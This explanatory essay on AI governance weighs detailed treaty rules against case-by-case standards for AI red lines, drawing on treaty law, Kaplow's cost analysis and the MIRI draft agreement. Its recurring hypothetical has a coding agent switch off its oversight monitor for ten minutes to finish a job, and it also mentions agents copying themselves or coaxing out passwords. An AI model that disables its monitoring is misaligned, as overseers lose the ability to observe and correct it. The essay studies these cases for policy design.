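# Codifying AI red lines in advance or developing them case by case

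## What an AI red line is and how it gets its meaning

An AI red line is a prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use that applies regardless of the benefits of crossing it. Proposed red lines would prohibit AI systems from copying themselves without permission, helping people build biological weapons, taking over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, or rating citizens on their conduct. The European Union has banned some AI uses, several AI companies have written related limits into their safety policies, and a civil society campaign has asked governments for an international agreement.

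Most of these lines are a sentence long, so somebody has to decide what the sentence covers, such as whether a given act counts as copying or a given arrangement counts as human control. Lawmakers can define this in the text before they apply it to anyone, or they can let courts, commissions, regulators or the practice of states and companies settle it as cases come up. Which approach suits AI better is an open question, partly because some of the harms would be irreversible, so correcting the definition afterward would be too late.

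A red line differs from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards or a halt. A developer that adds the safeguards may continue past a threshold, but safeguards do not permit it to cross a red line. Advocates justify this rigidity by the kind of harm involved. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) bases the case on large-scale, irreversible damage to society. In practice the two ideas overlap. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign that The Future Society runs with the French Center for AI Safety, defines red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances. Yet its examples of lines already in operation include a conditional halt, OpenAI's promise to stop developing a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

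### Uses and behaviours

A ban on social scoring prohibits a use of AI. In social scoring, an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them better or worse for it. The software may be an ordinary statistical model that a bank could lawfully run on loan applications. The ban applies to what people do with the software, so it binds whoever deploys it.

Unauthorised self-replication is a behaviour. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of its own actions, might copy its files to another server and start running there even if nobody asked it to. A ban on this falls on the developer, who has to build a system that will not do it even on request. Some subjects can be covered by both a use ban and a behaviour ban. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives surveillance as an example.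 A use ban stops a city from watching its streets with AI, while a behaviour ban requires an agent to refuse to track the neighbours, even when its owner says it is for home security.

The difference between uses and behaviours affects enforcement. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI expect governments to police uses mostly by punishing violations, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviours, they expect design requirements before release as well. The OECD essay goes further and would require developers to prove in advance that a system will stay within the line, though it says it is doubtful that anyone could prove this of current large language models. This requirement would make the line's definition especially important, because developers cannot prove that they comply with a line that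 has not been clearly defined.

An early list of behavioural lines shows how much locating remains. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Under its five entries, no AI system should:

- be able to make copies or better versions of itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped;
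- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

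Three of the five red lines ban an ability, so a system could breach them in a laboratory test without harming anyone. The line on power seeking bans actions. Four of the five depend on a word of degree ("unduly," "substantially," "serious" or "consistently"). The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and asked for methods of testing each line before there was any meaningful risk of a system crossing it.

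Power seeking is the hardest of these to define. The OECD essay questions whether it includes giving a persuasive answer, or requesting more computing power to finish a harmless task. It suggests either listing special cases or narrowing the definition to actions that leave the system with substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, though "substantially" is itself vague. Self-replication seems easier to define because copying is an identifiable event, but it can be unclear whether the copying was authorised, as when a user tells an agent to work fast and it starts three copies of itself to split up the job. Russell and colleagues want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, and they concede that several popular candidates don't meet these criteria. What counts as useful advice on weapons, for instance, depends on what the person asking intends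 and already knows.

### Ten minutes without a monitor

The line "no system that cannot be kept under meaningful human control" is close to the "termination principle" in the Global Call's list of examples. That principle would ban developing any system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful human control of it. The campaign also uses "meaningful human control" in its line on autonomous weapons, where the phrase describes how armed forces use a weapon.

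Now suppose that a company leaves a coding agent running overnight. A second program, the monitor, reads everything the agent does and alerts an engineer if something looks wrong. When the monitor slows down a large job, the agent switches it off, finishes the job, and switches it back on ten minutes later. Nothing breaks, and an engineer finds the gap in the logs the next morning. Has the company crossed the line?

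The company's lawyer would first focus on the word "cannot", arguing that one lapse hardly shows that nobody can control the system, since the agent escaped supervision only once and the engineer could have cut the power at any point. But nobody was going to cut the power, because the alert that would have prompted it came from the monitor. The company probably has the stronger argument on the wording of the termination principle, since the off switch worked throughout. It is unclear which side has the stronger argument on the broader line.

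"Human control" could mean that a person watches the system, that a person can step in, or that the system does what the person intended. The monitor was a program, so the company lost human control for those ten minutes only if automated monitoring counts as human control. Otherwise, the ten minutes were no different from the rest of the night, because no person was watching at any point.

Only the word "meaningful" covers duration and stakes, and ten minutes matter less when an agent is tidying test files than when it has access to a power grid. "System" is also vague. It could mean the underlying model, in which case every customer running that model has a problem, or only this installation, in which case the company can quickly cure the breach by removing the agent's access to the monitor's settings. The sentence also leaves open who has to prove what, whether the same ten minutes in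 a test environment would count, and whether it matters that a user had told the agent to remove anything that slowed the job.

Specifying a red line in advance means answering such questions in the prohibition's text, annexes or numerical thresholds. An annex might provide that a developer breaches the line if an agent in live use takes an action that leaves authorised staff unable to observe the agent for more than sixty seconds. The developer of the overnight agent would then be in breach, the log would be enough to prove it, and every developer could have known beforehand that such an action was a breach. Lawyers call a norm a rule when most of its content is set before people act.

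Case-by-case elaboration leaves the sentence unchanged and hands the questions to an interpretive body, which here means any court, commission, committee or regulator whose readings of the prohibition others rely on. The body might hold that the ten minutes were a breach because the agent had removed the only way a person would have noticed trouble. A year later, it might find no breach when an agent muted one monitor out of three. After a dozen such decisions, developers would have a fair idea of where the line is. This kind of norm is a standard, which gets most of its content when someone applies it. Rules and standards take different amounts of effort to write, follow and enforce.

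The OECD essay describes a drafting method that could serve either route. Drafters mark out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then narrow the grey area between them through analysis and case studies. This is codifying in advance if they work through imagined cases before adoption, and case-by-case development if a committee applies much the same method to real incidents afterwards.

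Most real regimes mix the two, and could hardly avoid it. *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, a scholarly commentary on treaty law, starts from the premise that no legal text is ever free of doubt about its scope, so whoever applies one must also interpret it. Even under the sixty-second annex, someone must decide who counts as authorised staff, and whether an engineer who could have read the raw logs was really "unable to observe". Conversely, even the vaguest line covers some cases that nobody would contest, such as an agent that locks its operators out for a month.

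The designer of such a regime therefore chooses who decides, when they decide, and how anyone corrects a bad decision. With a detailed text, the negotiators decide, perhaps years ahead, and states correct mistakes by amending the text. With an open text, the interpretive body decides once it has facts to consider, and mistakes are corrected when the body changes its mind or the states overrule it. The timing of enforcement is separate, since a licensing authority can apply a vague standard before a model's release and a court can apply the sixty-second rule after a disaster.

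### How international law treats an unclear line

If the red line is in a treaty, article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires readers to interpret its words in good faith, according to their ordinary meaning, in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The text includes the preamble and any annexes. A term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one. This method helps only a little with the overnight agent. The ordinary meaning of "control" does not specify a number of minutes. A stated purpose of preventing loss of control would favour a strict reading, but a second stated purpose of spreading the benefits of AI would favour a looser one.

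Article 31 also requires interpreters to take into account any subsequent agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any subsequent practice in applying it that establishes their agreement. States could meet two years after ratification and agree, without amending the treaty, that an agent which disables its monitor for any length of time is out of control. If the parties, or a body they have empowered, adopt a reading as binding on them, it is an authoritative interpretation. Practice establishes agreement more slowly. If one government after another treats ten-minute lapses in monitoring as breaches and the rest go along with it, the pattern becomes evidence of what they all take the line to mean. One government's practice is not enough, and neither is a company's, because companies are not parties to the treaty.

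Amending the treaty is more cumbersome because articles 39 and 40 require a new agreement. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, that agreement does not bind existing parties that don't join it. Changing a limit from sixty seconds to ten could therefore leave different states bound by different limits.

Under article 32, interpreters may consult the drafting history and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty, either to confirm a reading or to find one where article 31 leaves the meaning ambiguous or obscure or produces a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If negotiators had discussed a ten-minute grace period and dropped it, that record could count against the company. A member of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, has described both articles as reflecting customary law. They would then also apply to states that never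 ratified the Convention, including the United States.

Suppose next that an international court rules the ten minutes a breach. A later court with a similar case need not follow that ruling. In English or American law the rulings of higher courts bind lower ones, but international law has no such general doctrine. States make the law, largely by consent, and a judgment is only a means of establishing what the law already is. Under the current formulation, in the International Law Commission's draft *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), courts may follow earlier decisions on the same or similar issues, but those decisions are not legally binding precedent unless a specific instrument or rule makes them so. The Commission still listed the topic as work in progress in March 2026.

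The "unless" would allow the drafters of an AI treaty to make its court's rulings binding in later cases. Even without such a provision, courts tend to stay consistent with their earlier decisions. In the International Law Commission's 2024 debate, one member complained that the draft missed this, and pointed out that the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had stressed consistency with its prior decisions where it lacked sufficient reason to depart from them. A decision that later decision-makers follow without being legally obliged to is a de facto precedent. Under the Commission's draft, its weight depends on, among other things, the quality of the reasoning, the decision-makers' expertise, how far they agreed, and how states received the decision.

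These rules bind only the states that join the treaty. A country that hosts a large AI developer could stay out, and under article 34 of the Vienna Convention the treaty would not bind it without its consent. Such a country could still be bound, mainly through customary international law, which is unwritten law formed by general state practice that states accept as legally required. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out the two elements, a general practice and its acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*. If every government forced agents with disabled monitors offline only because insurers insisted on it, the practice would exist without any sense of legal duty. A duty that every government proclaimed but none acted on would also fall short, because there would be no practice. When both elements exist, the rule binds all states except a persistent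 objector, which is a state that opposed the rule throughout its formation.

### Where things stood in December 2026

No binding global agreement on AI red lines exists. The Global Call launched on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, a number that has since passed 300. It urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 that was already operational and had robust enforcement. The campaign's roadmap was more modest and hoped for either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them by the same date. The campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Its organisers report that the same six concerns came up in every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's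 safety. Agreement on these subjects doesn't settle the case of the overnight agent.

Older instruments partly cover AI red lines. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the states that join it, but only to general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance is not binding, though all 193 member states adopted it.

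The latest push came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who called on states at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He said states should develop the framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

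None of those items is a prohibition, so a framework built to this plan would have evaluators and test methods before it had any red lines. The evaluators could end up being the first to define words like "control" in practice. The outright ban that Guterres supports is on autonomous weapons, and he again urged negotiations for a binding treaty on them. He leaves office at the end of December. The UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice on the subject, meets in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

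## When a detailed rule pays and when a case-by-case standard does

Negotiators might need months to agree on the sixty-second annex for the overnight agent. They could write "meaningful human control" in an afternoon, but lawyers would then have to work out what the phrase covers each time a developer asked, and regulators would have to do the same each time they judged a possible breach. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the Harvard economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the best-known analysis of this trade-off. Whether a rule or a standard is better depends mainly on how often the question will come up.

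### Kaplow's comparison

In one of Kaplow's examples, a legislature can ban driving above 55 miles an hour on expressways or ban driving at an excessive speed. Somebody has to study roads, cars and accidents before choosing the number. If the law bans "excessive speed" instead, nobody has to do this until a driver is in court, but then the court must decide what speed was too fast as well as how fast the driver was going. Drivers who want to obey that law have to guess what it allows or pay for advice, and some will guess wrong.

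A rule therefore costs more to draft and less to use. Call the drafting costs F_R for the rule and F_S for the standard. Each case then costs c_R or c_S on average, which covers legal advice, adjudication and errors, meaning the harm done when people or courts get the line wrong. Over n cases the rule costs F_R + n·c_R in total, and the standard costs F_S + n·c_S. The rule is cheaper when

n(c_S − c_R) > F_R − F_S

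The left side of the inequality is what the rule saves in use, and the right side is the extra cost of writing it. The inequality is a condensed form of an argument Kaplow makes mostly in words.

In an invented example, a rule costs 100 to write (F_R) and 4 per case (c_R), while a standard costs 20 to write (F_S) and 12 per case (c_S). The rule costs 80 more to write and saves 8 per case, so it breaks even at 10 cases. If lawmakers have to revise it three times at 40 each, the extra drafting cost rises to 200 and the break-even point to 25 cases.

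| Cases | Standard | Rule, never revised | Rule, revised three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 120 | 240 |
| 10 | 140 | 140 | 260 |
| 25 | 320 | 200 | 320 |
| 40 | 500 | 260 | 380 |

A "case" here is any occasion when somebody needs to know whether something is allowed, so most cases never reach a court. Millions of people drive on expressways for every one who contests a speeding ticket, and a 55 mph limit saves all of them some guesswork.

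Kaplow argues that the crudeness critics often complain of in rules comes from simplicity, and that a rule need not be simple. A speed limit could vary with rain, traffic and the driver's age, while a judge applying a standard of "excessive speed" might consider only how fast the car was going. To compare the two fairly, we should therefore take a rule and a standard that depend on the same facts, and ask whether it is cheaper to decide how those facts matter before anyone acts or afterwards.

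### A handful of developers

Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a behavioural red line for frontier developers may produce few cases. The cases also differ. One agent mutes its monitor, another copies itself to finish a job faster, and a third talks an employee into giving it a password. A sixty-second limit on muting helps only with the first. The limit may also be out of date within a year or two if developers change how they supervise agents.

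The invented numbers can show how these problems add up. Suppose five developers each face two hard questions a year about human control, and revising the rule costs 40 a year. If the rule answered all ten questions, it would save 80 a year, enough to cover the revisions and recover the drafting cost in two years. If it answered only a third of them, it would save about 27 a year, less than the cost of revision, so it would not recover its drafting cost however long the regime lasted.

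This favours a standard for frontier developers, but the result depends on what one counts. A company might run an agent a million times a month, and on each run a person or a program has to determine whether the agent is under control. A program can easily check a sixty-second limit every time, but somebody has to decide what to measure before it can apply a word like "meaningful". Where compliance has to be automatic, n is enormous, and even a rule that takes a lot of work to write may soon be worth the effort.

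Bans on uses also tend to apply to many cases. A ban on social scoring covers every city office and company that might rate people. Most of them have no specialist lawyers, and many will have similar questions. The same treaty could sensibly have a detailed rule for social scoring and a looser standard for power seeking.

The cost of errors is the hardest to estimate. If nobody revises an outdated rule, c_R rises, because developers comply with a limit that no longer prevents the harm. In the example, the rule's advantage disappears once c_R reaches 12. This could easily happen with treaties, which are hard to amend. An average cost per case is also a poor guide when a single case could cause a loss that nobody can recover from.

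### Notice, gaming and trust

Total costs don't show who bears them or whether that is fair. If the standard required only "meaningful human control" and a regulator fined the company for the ten minutes, the company could reasonably object that nobody had told it that this was a breach. In Kaplow's framework, this uncertainty is a cost of advice and error, but for an engineer who faces prosecution it is an injustice, even if the sums are small. The regulator could apply its first ruling on each new question only to later conduct, but then the first developer to cross the line would escape punishment.

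A precise rule also gives fair notice to people who want to get around it. Schauer's *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006) gives an example from American securities law, which puts special restrictions on anyone who owns more than 10 per cent of a class of a company's shares. The restrictions don't cover an owner of 9.99 per cent who trades on inside information, but they do cover an owner of 10.01 per cent who has none. Similarly, a developer subject to a sixty-second limit on how long agents may go unobserved could build agents that go unobserved for fifty-nine seconds at a time. Under a standard, the regulator could treat that design as evidence of bad faith.

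Developers can game standards too. If a standard requires reasonable safeguards, compliance depends largely on what a safeguard would have cost. The developer knows this cost better than the regulator does and has an incentive to exaggerate it. With a fixed limit, nobody has to establish the developer's costs.

For governments, the most important factor missing from Kaplow's inequality may be power. A state that ratifies a one-sentence ban accepts whatever the interpretive body later makes of the sentence. A government with large AI companies at home might refuse to join because it worries that its rivals will control that body or that the body will expand its own role. With a detailed annex, the government can see most of what it is agreeing to. On the other hand, vague wording sometimes makes a treaty possible, because states that would never agree on sixty seconds may all accept "meaningful".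 The inequality leaves out this benefit too.

### Whether decisions settle into something better

The invented example has so far assumed that every case under the standard costs 12. As Kaplow recognised, that is too pessimistic if later decision-makers follow earlier ones, because the first rulings then partly serve as a rule. Suppose six decisions settle the main questions, and every later case costs 4, as it would under the rule. The standard's extra cost in use then stops at 48, which is less than the 80 it saved in drafting, so its total cost stays lower however many cases arise. The same holds whenever fewer than ten decisions settle the main questions.

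Economists have used models and data to study whether decisions settle, and whether they settle on anything sensible. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) gives an optimistic answer based on a mathematical model. In the model, appellate judges have their own policy preferences. A judge who dislikes a precedent can "distinguish" it by holding that the new case differs in some fact that the earlier court did not consider. This takes effort, so judges do it only when they care enough.

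In the model, a later judge can change the rule only by adding a new factual dimension while respecting the original threshold, and any such change takes the same fixed effort (Ponzetto 2010, *Political Economics* lecture slides). In the case of the overnight agent, the first tribunal might make everything depend on how long the monitor was off. A second tribunal could not simply replace that time limit with another, but it could add a test for how much damage the agent was able to do, with one damage cut-off for short lapses and another for long ones.

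Each judge in the model bends the law towards a personal view. But judges disagree, and their biases tend to cancel out over time while the law takes account of more facts. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo. Under the theorem, the law improves on average but does not necessarily reach the best rule. *The Evolution of Precedent*, an earlier working paper by the pair, found that judge-made law converges to efficient rules only under very special circumstances.

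The result also depends on judges distinguishing precedents instead of overruling them. A companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), models appellate courts that can replace old rules with new ones. In that model, the law becomes unstable and rarely converges to efficiency. An AI tribunal that reversed itself whenever its membership changed would resemble this second model. Even a tribunal that kept its precedents might hear too few cases, and have too narrow a group of judges, for the judges' biases to cancel out.

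Timing is another problem, because a court usually rules after people have made their investments. *Statute Law or Case Law?* (Anderlini, Felli and Riboni, 2008) studies this problem. Statutes are always incomplete, so courts that can adapt the law have an advantage over courts that must follow a fixed text. But once the money is spent, adaptable courts are tempted to do what is best for the parties in front of them and neglect the effect on people who have yet to decide what to do. Economists call this time inconsistency.

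The model is about economic transactions, but the same problem could affect AI. Before training starts, a regulator may want every developer to believe that it will block any AI model that crosses the line. Once a company has spent a billion dollars and has customers waiting, blocking the model looks wasteful, and the regulator may look for a reading of "control" that lets it through. Such leniency would defeat the purpose of a red line.

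Precedent somewhat reduces the temptation to be lenient, because a lenient ruling today encourages lenient rulings later, and a court that cares about the future will take this into account. In *Why stare decisis?*, Felli, Anderlini and Riboni (2011) find that a duty to follow precedent (*stare decisis*) moves decisions towards what would have been efficient in advance. Anderlini and colleagues also conclude that case law does better than statute law where circumstances vary a lot or change often, and worse where they are uniform and stable. Circumstances in frontier AI clearly vary and change, but the sunk costs are unusually large, so a flexible regulator would need some other protection against leniency, such as a duty to decide before training begins.

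The best direct test of convergence is less encouraging than the Cardozo theorem. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010), in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, collected 461 decisions from 1970 to 2005 in which American state appellate courts applied the economic loss rule to construction disputes. The rule generally bars people from suing for negligence over a purely financial loss, so they have to rely on a contract. For instance, a defective foundation may cost the buyer of a new house a lot of money without injuring anyone or damaging other property. Courts have to decide when to make exceptions.

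Over those 35 years the law did not settle, and it developed differently in different states. In the working-paper version, which used 465 decisions, Niblett and colleagues report that the claims plaintiffs chose to bring, the relative economic power of the parties, and federal precedents that did not bind the state courts all influenced the law's development. The influence of economic power should worry anyone who plans to have courts define an AI red line in disputes with some of the world's richest companies.

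One doctrine in one industry can't show that precedent generally fails, and disagreement between states doesn't mean that the law was unpredictable within each state. Still, these courts had hundreds of cases, professional judges and a fairly narrow question, and an AI tribunal would probably have none of these in its first decade. Levmore (2019), in *Convergence and Then Downstream Divergence in Torts and Other Law*, sees a wider pattern in which legal systems agree on aims and starting points and then diverge in the details. In AI, governments following this pattern would all require human control but disagree about the ten minutes. If so, the six-case assumption looks optimistic, at least where several courts share the work and nobody can make them agree.

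### An unrepresentative first case

Case-by-case decisions might quickly settle on a bad rule. Schauer's main argument is that this is likely, because a court sees one case and makes law for many. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the common law because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards", but Schauer thinks this may be a defect.

A general rule should suit the whole range of cases it will govern, but a judge resolving a real dispute tends to assume that the other cases look like this one. Schauer draws on psychology to explain why. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), so someone who lived through a hurricane last week will overestimate the chance of another. They also start from the first example they consider and adjust too little (anchoring), even when experimenters warn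 them about the effect. And they look for the prominent features of the first case in later ones. The judge also has to decide who wins, and may choose whichever general rule most directly gives the right result for these parties.

Schauer's best-known example is *New York Times v. Sullivan*, from 1964. A public official in Alabama had won a libel judgment against the newspaper, in a case that threatened to let hostile juries cripple the civil rights movement. The US Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes it very hard for public officials to win libel cases anywhere in the country. Schauer says the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had been asked for one without this case before them, though he doesn't say the rule was wrong. No other country adopted the rule in the next forty years.

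In *Kumho Tire* (1999), an expert witness blamed a manufacturing defect for the failure of a tyre that its owners had driven bald and repaired badly several times. The Court used the case to set a general test for expert testimony. According to Schauer, the Court wrote a rule to catch bogus experts without any serious data on how common they were.

The overnight agent would make a dangerous first case for the same reason. The gap in monitoring did no harm, so a tribunal would want to let the company off, and might explain that short gaps do not count as loss of control while people can still shut the system down. The same reasoning would then apply to an agent with access to a power grid. If the first case had involved the power grid agent, the tribunal might have banned every gap in monitoring, including harmless ones during software updates.

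Rachlinski's *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking* (2006) reviews experiments that support this worry. In one, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon asked people whether a defendant should be liable for posting allegedly defamatory material on an internet bulletin board. Participants who read that the defendant had a good character were more likely to find in the defendant's favour. The character evidence also changed their answers to the general question of whether the internet is like a newspaper. A likeable AI company might similarly affect a tribunal's view of whether automated monitoring counts as human control.

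In another experiment, Cass Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages for an outrageous fraud and for a serious injury from a dangerous product. Awards were higher for the fraud when each person saw only one case, but people who saw both awarded more for the injury. Judging the cases separately reversed their ranking, which is a reason for an interpretive body to look at several incidents together.

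Rachlinski also argues that people handle statistics badly when they judge a single case. Suppose that one agent in a thousand evades its monitor and that a test for evasion is right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that fails the test has only about a 1 per cent chance of having evaded its monitor, because the test wrongly flags about a hundred agents for every one it catches. Most people would conclude that the agent had probably evaded its monitor. Someone drafting a rule for a thousand agents is more likely to notice this mistake than someone deciding about one.

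Schauer doubts the claim by defenders of case law that later cases will correct a mistaken first ruling, partly because disputes tend to reach higher courts only when both sides think they can win. If the first ruling is clear, the people it clearly disadvantages will usually settle, even if it is mistaken, and the court may never get a suitable case for changing it. As repeat players, frontier developers have a reason to challenge rulings they dislike but not rulings that are too lenient, so the mistakes that matter most for safety might last the longest.

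Schauer adds that the argument is stronger when the first decision sets a precise norm that outweighs competing interests. An AI red line is meant to outweigh all such interests, so it is close to the worst subject for a broad ruling in an unusual first case.

### Drafters who have no cases

None of this helps the advocates of a detailed text if drafters guess even worse. Rachlinski gives several examples of American laws that their drafters plainly did not understand. Congress wrote the racketeering statute RICO to fight the mafia, but litigants later used it against tobacco companies and anti-abortion protesters. Congress introduced the alternative minimum tax to catch a small number of wealthy people who paid no income tax, but by 2000 government auditors expected it to reach up to 17 million taxpayers within a decade. The Supreme Court halted a nearly finished dam under the Endangered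 Species Act to protect a small fish.

Rachlinski points out that courts at least have ways of noticing such errors. An appeal court is further from the emotions of the trial, and courts in other places may answer the same question differently, so lawyers can compare the results. A statute stays in force until the legislature revisits it. But Rachlinski makes an exception for the US Supreme Court, which has no higher court to review its decisions and no equal court to compare them with. A single world tribunal for AI would be in the same position.

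Sherwin offers a different defence in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). Studying precedents and looking for analogies forces judges to consider other cases, which widens their view even if they don't follow the precedents. This seems right for a mature body of law, but it would be much less help to the first tribunal to interpret "human control" of an AI agent, because there would be hardly any earlier decisions to read.

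Schauer accepts much of the criticism, acknowledging that legislatures also react to vivid events and citing Megan's Law, which American lawmakers passed after the murder of a seven-year-old girl. People who draft without a real case may become preoccupied with an imaginary one. This is a serious possibility for AI. A drafter who pictures a model secretly copying itself across the internet may write a good rule for that and miss the agent that mutes its monitor to save time. Schauer suspects that real cases distort more than imagined ones because a court has to resolve them, but offers this as a hypothesis for someone else to test. Schauer also admits that the legal examples may be unrepresentative, so they can't settle the question.

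So the argument against broad first rulings is stronger than the argument for writing everything down in advance. Schauer recommends deciding early cases narrowly and delaying general rules until the court has seen a wider range of cases, or giving the job to an agency or standing committee that can collect data on many cases at once. Sherwin agrees about narrow rulings and would treat early rules as provisional until a significant number of cases have confirmed them. For the overnight agent, a narrow ruling would settle only whether this company breached the line on these facts, and leave the power grid to a later case.

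Such caution leaves developers with little guidance in the meantime, and each new case remains expensive to decide. Because there are only a few frontier developers, it could take years to collect enough cases for a sound general rule, and by then the early cases may concern systems that nobody uses any more. A committee could shorten the wait by asking developers to report near misses, which are far more common than disputes.

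## Writing the whole line into the agreement

Negotiators who don't want to wait years for cases can try to settle the meaning of a red line in the agreement itself. One of the most complete attempts for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers want governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

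The first article sets the red line. No party may develop or deploy superintelligence or let anyone in its territory do so. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so most of the other articles deal with things that an inspector can count or look up.

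### The drafter's tools

The basic tool is a closed definition, which lists everything a term covers. Under the MIRI draft, a "covered chip cluster" is any connected or co-located set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have to move every such cluster into a declared and monitored facility. One of the examples after the definition is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which rules out the argument that separate machines are separate clusters. Two such servers would have exactly 16 chips, so they would fall outside the definition.

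The draft allows any research that is not on its restricted list, but larger training runs may use only the training techniques on a whitelist. The whitelist already excludes a dangerous method that nobody foresaw, whereas a list of prohibitions would need an update first. The disadvantage is that harmless new methods also have to wait for approval.

Drafters can also use a presumption. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developer's intent. Other clauses anticipate attempts to get around the limits. Developers must count their computing operations by whichever of two methods gives the higher total, and governments may not split up a cluster to get it under the limit.

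Details that change quickly can go in an annex, which the parties may be able to revise by a simpler procedure than the treaty itself. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simpler procedure for technical changes.

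Scher and colleagues leave several annexes blank, including those that would define AI chips precisely and describe how to monitor chip factories. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left its inspection details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The precedent is sensible, but even this draft postpones some of the hardest definitions.

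### A limit below the models of 2025

The central number in the draft is 10^24 floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, and training a large model takes an enormous number of them. The draft has three bands:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, a developer needs approval before starting and has to accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without asking.

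Several well-known models of 2025 were already over the upper limit. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The draft limits further training of any existing model to 10^23 but doesn't prohibit the use of models already over the limit, because many of them are free to download.

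Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They limited computing power instead, as a proxy that a developer can estimate in advance and an inspector can check. Nobody knows how much computing power produces a dangerous model either, but they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. They therefore chose a number below the level at which they expected danger, leaving some room for algorithms to improve. There are precedents for setting a limit below what already exists, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

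The lower threshold fits the rule on chip clusters. With 16 H100s running at half their top speed, a developer would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Hobbyists are unlikely to pass 10^22 by accident, and a secret project would find it impractical to reach 10^24 on hardware small enough to escape monitoring.

All this depends on the algorithms staying roughly as they are. Historically, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^24 / 3^t after t years, and this drops to 10^22 when

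t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

If the trend continued, in a little over four years anyone could train today's banned model without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind current language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold.

Their answer is to restrict the research as well. The draft covers four kinds of work: training methods that would significantly increase a general system's abilities or dramatically reduce the computing power it needs, methods for training across scattered sites, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. "Significantly" and "dramatically" are vague, so the precise limit on computing holds only as long as somebody can decide which research is restricted. Although MIRI's researchers set out to write down as much as they could, the draft leaves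 these decisions to a Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories and answer researchers' questions.

### Who may move the limit

The draft creates two main organs. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints.

| What changes | Who decides | Vote |
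|---|---|---|
| Training limits, cluster size, technical definitions, the whitelist | Technical Body, through the Director-General | Any Council member can veto |
| The list of restricted research and its boundaries | Research Controls division of the Technical Body | Any Council member can veto |
| Urgent changes to training limits, cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research | Director-General alone | None for 30 days, then the Council must approve, and any member can veto |
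| The articles themselves | Executive Council | Consensus of its members |

Other countries may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote on what the agreement means. An amendment takes effect for everyone once the Council agrees.

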